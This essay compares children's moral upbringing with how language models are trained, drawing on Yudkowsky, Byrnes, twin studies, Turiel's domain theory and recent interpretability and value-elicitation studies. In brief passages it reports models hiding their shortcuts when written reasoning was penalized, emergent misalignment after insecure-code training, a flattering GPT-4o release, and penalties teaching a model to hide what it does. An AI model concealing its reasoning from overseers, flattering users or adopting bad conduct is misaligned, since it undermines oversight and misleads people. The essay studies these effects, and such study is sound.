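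Two of the proposals have some experimental support, since Minder and colleagues' first-person reflections improved choices in dilemmas when they were included throughout pretraining. But preparing the text could be harder than it looks. Aydin and colleagues would have an existing model rewrite the corpus, which they consider safe because nobody in a closed setting would be trying to trick it. Cloud and colleagues found, however, that a model can pass on traits to another model through text that doesn't express them, at least when the two share a base model, so the rewriting model could pass on traits its developers didn't intend.

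Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, object that model raising leaves open how anyone could inspect the values it instils. They propose writing some values as properties that a program can check, each with a priority. To compare two actions, the program starts at the highest priority and works down until one action has fewer violations, then selects that action. If an attacker asks where someone is, the truth would endanger a life (priority 100), while a lie would only violate truthfulness (priority 50). The program therefore selects the lie, without a special rule about when lying is acceptable. If the two actions tie at every level, the program reports the case as undecided, and developers can turn it into a new lesson.

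The check's reliability depends on how accurately the situation is described. Something else has to recognize when emotional pressure counts as manipulation, and Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their program can't do this. A model that behaves well because a program vets each action is also only complying, in Kelman's sense. That may be enough for safety, but raising a model that would behave well without the check is a different aim.

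### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected in 2008 that upbringing works only on a creature built to respond to it. He described a story from an old science fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pry off the lever that makes it do this and install it on their own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks that kind but occasionally strict parenting is such a lever, and that the machinery it depends on is in the child.

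Yudkowsky compared children's tendency to return kindness for kindness to the way some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one whose fur is always thick, because it also has to sense the cold and respond to it. Anyone who sees only the cold and the fur may conclude that the cold alone explains the fur. By this analogy, the children's tendency would also be a complicated inherited response. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a later conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky applied the same analogy to present-day AI.

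Evolution shaped parents as well as children. In Grusec and Davidov's account, as human brains more than tripled in size, babies were born helpless and needed years of care, and adults evolved a strong motivation to provide it.

In the comments on *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, applies the objection to a text predictor growing up in a loving family. When the mother says "How are", the predictor learns to finish her sentence, because its training rewards it for predicting her words. It would learn when other people say "I'm hungry", but it would never say so out of hunger. Byrnes also imagines a chess program that wanders around the same home a child would have until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years and learns only chess.

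The objection also applies to Aydin and colleagues' scripted conversations. In one sample, a grandfather explains that people return kindness, and the child answers that this makes sense. A model trained on the script would learn to predict the grandfather's words as well as the child's. Grusec and Goodnow treated acceptance as a separate step that can fail even when a child understands the message, but here the scriptwriter takes that step for the learner by writing the child's agreement into the script.

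The strongest argument against the comparison is that developers choose the learning rule and the reward, which parents can't do. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, suggests that research scientists resemble evolution more than parents, because they determine what kinds of minds are possible, and that the engineers who train the models are more like early parents.

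Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* illustrates how much control over rewards might matter. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that internal reward 3,000 times a day, always at the right moment. Parents might offer praise a few times a day, sometimes after bad behavior they didn't notice, and the child may not like the praise. A developer's reward is closer to the child's internal one, because it changes the model whether or not the model "likes" it. But developers mostly reward what a model produces, which may not reveal how the model produced it. When Google accidentally penalized written reasoning as well, its model mentioned fewer of the shortcuts it took.

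Some of the machinery may also come from the training text. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing each emotional response line by line. A model trained on novels and letters has read many cases of people softening when someone treats them kindly, and it can write a character who does the same. Byrnes objects that this is imitation, and that children don't become human by reading the internet. That is true, but an imitated response might still serve the same function. It might work in familiar situations and fail in those the text doesn't cover.

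Experiments show that the same training affects some models more than others. In Törnberg and colleagues' study, feedback from partisan raters moved some models much further apart than others, and only a few open models became consistently misaligned after bad training. Yudkowsky's argument predicts such differences, although they may come more from the models' earlier training than from their design.

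### What twins have in common

The twin studies that Harris used to play down the influence of parents seem to support Yudkowsky too. *Nonshared environment* explains how they work. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the difference to genes, since identical twins are at least twice as similar genetically. Any family resemblance that genes can't explain counts as shared environment. Whatever makes twins from the same home differ, including errors of measurement, counts as nonshared environment. In the simplest version, with r for the correlation between twins,

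genes = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

shared environment = 2 × r fraternal − r identical

nonshared environment = 1 − r identical

Suppose the correlation is 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal ones. Genes then account for 40% of the variation, the shared environment for 5% and the nonshared environment for 55%.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* reports that identical twins raised apart are about as similar in personality as those raised together. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews twin studies of values and discusses a possible discrepancy between their findings and theories of how parents pass values on, even though values might be expected to depend more on the home than personality does.

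According to *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, attitudes may be an exception to the rule that the childhood home has little effect on adults. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* studied twins and their families and found that parents passed on authoritarian attitudes, such as deference to authority, partly through the environment. Parents had almost no environmental influence on a closely related political attitude, the belief that some groups should dominate others.

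The method can also understate parents' influence. *A Behavioral-Genetic Perspective on Children of Alcoholics* points out that if parents treat one twin more strictly than the other, the effect counts as nonshared environment. The formulas also assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' are. If more similar treatment accounted for 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation in the example, the genetic share would fall to 30% and the shared environment would double to 10%. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* adds that values passed down by culture can look just like genetically inherited ones unless researchers also study separated families.

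A deeper problem is that twin studies explain differences between people, while Yudkowsky's argument is about machinery that nearly all people have. A trait that everyone inherits causes no differences for a twin study to detect. The studies support the narrower claim that children with different genes can take different things from the same home. Byrnes explains the weak effect of parents by supposing that adults try out new jobs, friends and places until they find what suits their own inborn rewards. On that account, childhood lessons fade because people keep learning as adults under a reward their parents never controlled. A model has no inborn reward to return to, so a developer doesn't have to worry about this cause of parents' failure.

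### Children who disagree

Children also reject some of what adults teach them. Grusec and Davidov describe children as constructing their own values, whereas Freud thought they take over their parents' rules unchanged for fear of losing their parents' love. The psychologist Elliot Turiel gave a more specific account, called domain theory, in which children treat moral rules differently from conventions. Moral rules concern harm, fairness and rights, while conventions, such as calling a teacher by her surname, only keep a group running smoothly.

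To find out which kind of rule a child has in mind, researchers ask whether the act would be all right if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. In 1981 Judith Smetana found that even preschoolers were more likely to say that hitting would still be wrong without a rule than to say the same of breaking a nursery school convention. Turiel and Larry Nucci later asked children from strict religious communities whether stealing would be right if God commanded it, and most said it wouldn't. A child who only counted how often adults forbid things would have no reason to distinguish the two kinds of act, because adults forbid both.

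People don't all draw the line between moral rules and conventions in the same place. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead pet dog. Many people, especially poorer ones, thought these acts were wrong everywhere. Domain theory is better supported for hitting and stealing than for disgusting acts.

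In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for something like this distinction inside models. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and a similar number about breaches of social norms, a control based on Turiel's theory. For each concern, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that best represented the average difference between that concern's scenarios and the others. They then measured how far along that direction Reddit posts lay, using posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

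All seven base models separated moral posts from the social-norm baseline for all five concerns. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where they were largest, so some were slight. Post-training widened the gap for care in a small Llama model and narrowed all five gaps in a small Qwen model. In 68 of 70 cases, pushing a model's activity along one of the directions also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the push, so the models use these representations when answering.

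That still isn't Turiel's distinction. The models may only have separated topics, which doesn't require holding any moral views. Authority was the most strongly represented concern, and Turiel would class many rules about respecting it as conventions. Yu and colleagues also didn't ask the models whether an act would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it.

Even a model that answered those questions as a child would might not resist a bad lesson as a child would. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on documents about a school that allows pajamas, and another on documents about a school that allows hitting. Turiel's children would accept the first rule and say that the second school was wrong. Ordinary training works against this kind of resistance because it pushes hardest on the lesson that conflicts most with what the model has learned. As the discussion of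 inoculation showed, the push on an answer with probability p is 1 − p. If the model gives "hitting is fine here" a probability of 1% and "pajamas are fine here" a probability of 60%, the pushes are 0.99 and 0.40.

In emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code behaved as if they had classed the code as bad conduct and then adopted other kinds of bad conduct too. A child persuaded that hitting is fine has changed his mind about hitting, but these models may still distinguish right from wrong as they did before and now choose what they class as wrong.

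### Knowing a society from its writing

Children learn norms as members of a family and a society, whereas a base model has only read what members wrote. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 2024 that learning from the internet is therefore not socialization. Language models have had no primary socialization, the early immersion in a community that gives people their moral understanding. Developers try to socialize them afterwards by correcting them. Collins thinks that later machines, with better speech and vision, might acquire an equivalent of primary socialization, but he worries about who does the correcting in the meantime.

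Collins learned the language of gravitational-wave physics by talking with physicists for decades, without doing the physics himself. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine experts in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist. But a model in pretraining doesn't learn through conversation with people who can correct it, as Collins did.

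The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it's a mistake to compare a model with a child at all. She calls large models cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which pass on what other people have found out. Children also act on the world to discover things for themselves. On this view, asking what a model values makes as little sense as asking what a library believes. This describes a base model fairly well but a finished assistant less well, because an assistant refuses some requests and acts on others, and its developers can change which ones.

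If moral knowledge required membership of a society, base models should have very little of it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested how much they have, using a method that involves no human labels. They gave four base models claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", to be labelled true or false. A search algorithm starts with random labels for a few claims, then adds and changes labels to raise a score, which is in essence

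Σ log P(label of one claim | that claim, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

The score is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others. The algorithm therefore searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another, according to the model's predictions. The researchers compare these labels with people's judgments only after the search.

The verdicts matched people's at least 81% of the time in all four models. When asked directly, one of these models had done barely better than chance. A small Mistral model's accuracy on everyday moral cases from another test rose from 67% to 96%, but only from 49% to 60% on a task meant to test utilitarian thinking, in which the model judged which of two events was more pleasant. The method's error rate on whether particular groups have human rights was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the base models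 asked directly and 9.9% for their chatbot versions.

These results count against a strong reading of Collins, since models can evidently learn a good deal of a society's moral knowledge from its writing. The search itself used no human judgment, but the pretraining text was full of it. Some of the test's longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and others vote, and the models may well have been trained on some of those cases along with the verdicts. English-speaking crowd workers supplied most of the answers that counted as correct, and the test's creators had removed ambiguous cases. If most of a corpus came from a society that approved of slavery, the same search would presumably recover that society's verdicts.

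Knowing a society's verdicts is also different from following them or holding them. Alizadeh and colleagues moved from knowledge toward conduct by training a reward model, starting from the elicited labels, and using it to train an assistant. That assistant's answers won 71.7% of comparisons with those of an assistant trained on human labels. So a developer can use a model's own moral knowledge to shape its behavior, but the model didn't apply that knowledge by itself. Collins could also reasonably say that members of a society don't need a search algorithm to find out what other members think.

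### Shuffled, copied and without a body

Other differences between childhood and training are beyond dispute, and they weaken particular predictions. Developers usually shuffle the pretraining text, so a simple definition of honesty may come long after a memoir by a corrupt politician. This weakens the prediction that early experience matters most, because most models have no distinct early experience. The prediction applies only when developers arrange the order, as Aydin and colleagues want them to. A good teacher also adjusts each lesson to what the child can nearly do alone, which the psychologist Lev Vygotsky considered central to learning. Even a fixed sequence of text from simple to complex doesn't adjust to what the model can nearly do.

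The amount of text used to train models weakens Sutherland's prediction about frequency. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, and Olmo 3 trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. Sutherland relied on differences in the company people keep. Some children rarely hear an excuse for theft, but the training text of any model trained on a large part of the web contains thousands of them, along with rebuttals. Two such models therefore can't differ much in which values they were exposed to, though they can still differ in which values training teaches them to use, and in what situations.

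Small children depend on their parents for food and comfort, so they have something to lose when a parent is angry or turns cold. A model has no body and no such dependence. This weakens the prediction that explanations work better than penalties, to the extent that the prediction rests on fear and guilt. A training penalty can't distract a model from the person it harmed, as a parent's anger can distract a child, so penalties might do less harm to the model's learning, though they could still teach it to hide what it does.

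Many copies of a model, all with the same weights, talk with different people at once. The prediction about peers' rewards depends on two friends changing each other over months, and no single user has that relationship with the weights. Training pools reactions from many users, although a model that keeps notes on one person could still develop something like a private friendship in its context. Saved copies also weaken the prediction that old habits partly survive correction, because a developer can restore an earlier version of a model, which no therapist can do with a teenager. OpenAI was able to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one within days.

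The prediction about identification is weaker for a base model, which has many characters, than for a child, who has only one self to protect. A single narrator, as Aydin and colleagues propose, might give the model a default voice. But a model that reads *Moby Dick* through a narrator still has to predict what Captain Ahab says next, so it would learn the other characters too.

### What a theory needs from its learner

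A researcher can check what a theory of upbringing requires before applying it to AI models. Some mechanisms require only exposure or reward. The matching law, for example, does not depend on friendship. Others also require attachment to a caregiver, empathy with a victim or a stake in belonging to a group. Freud's account assumes a child who fears losing love, and labelling theory assumes someone with a reputation to lose. A single theory can include both kinds of mechanism. In Dishion's theory, a friend's laughter is both a simple reward and a sign of the friend's good opinion.

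A theory that fails this test may still predict correctly, because something else in the model could have the same effect as the missing ingredient. People who seem to lack an ingredient can show whether a skill depends on it. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic inmates failed to distinguish moral wrongs from broken conventions, which suggested that the distinction requires empathy. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 inmates how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick those out. The inmates' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. People may therefore need little empathy to know the difference, which makes it less surprising that base models, which have no one to empathize with, know so much about it. Acting on that knowledge could still require more empathy than having it does.

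The most informative experiment on a model would test a prediction specific to Hoffman's empathy-based theory, that reasons about a victim's suffering work better than equally clear reasons of another kind. Researchers could train three copies of a model on identical good conduct, with explanations that mention the person harmed for one copy, the rule for another, and the assistant's reputation for the third. They would then test all three in new situations, some with an obvious victim and some without. If the three kinds of reason worked equally well, explanations would still be useful, but not because of empathy. If reasons about victims worked better, especially in new situations with a victim, something in the model would be serving part of the function that empathy serves in children. Researchers could look for it in a set of internal features that Yu and colleagues found in a Llama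 model, which respond separately to physical suffering and emotional distress.
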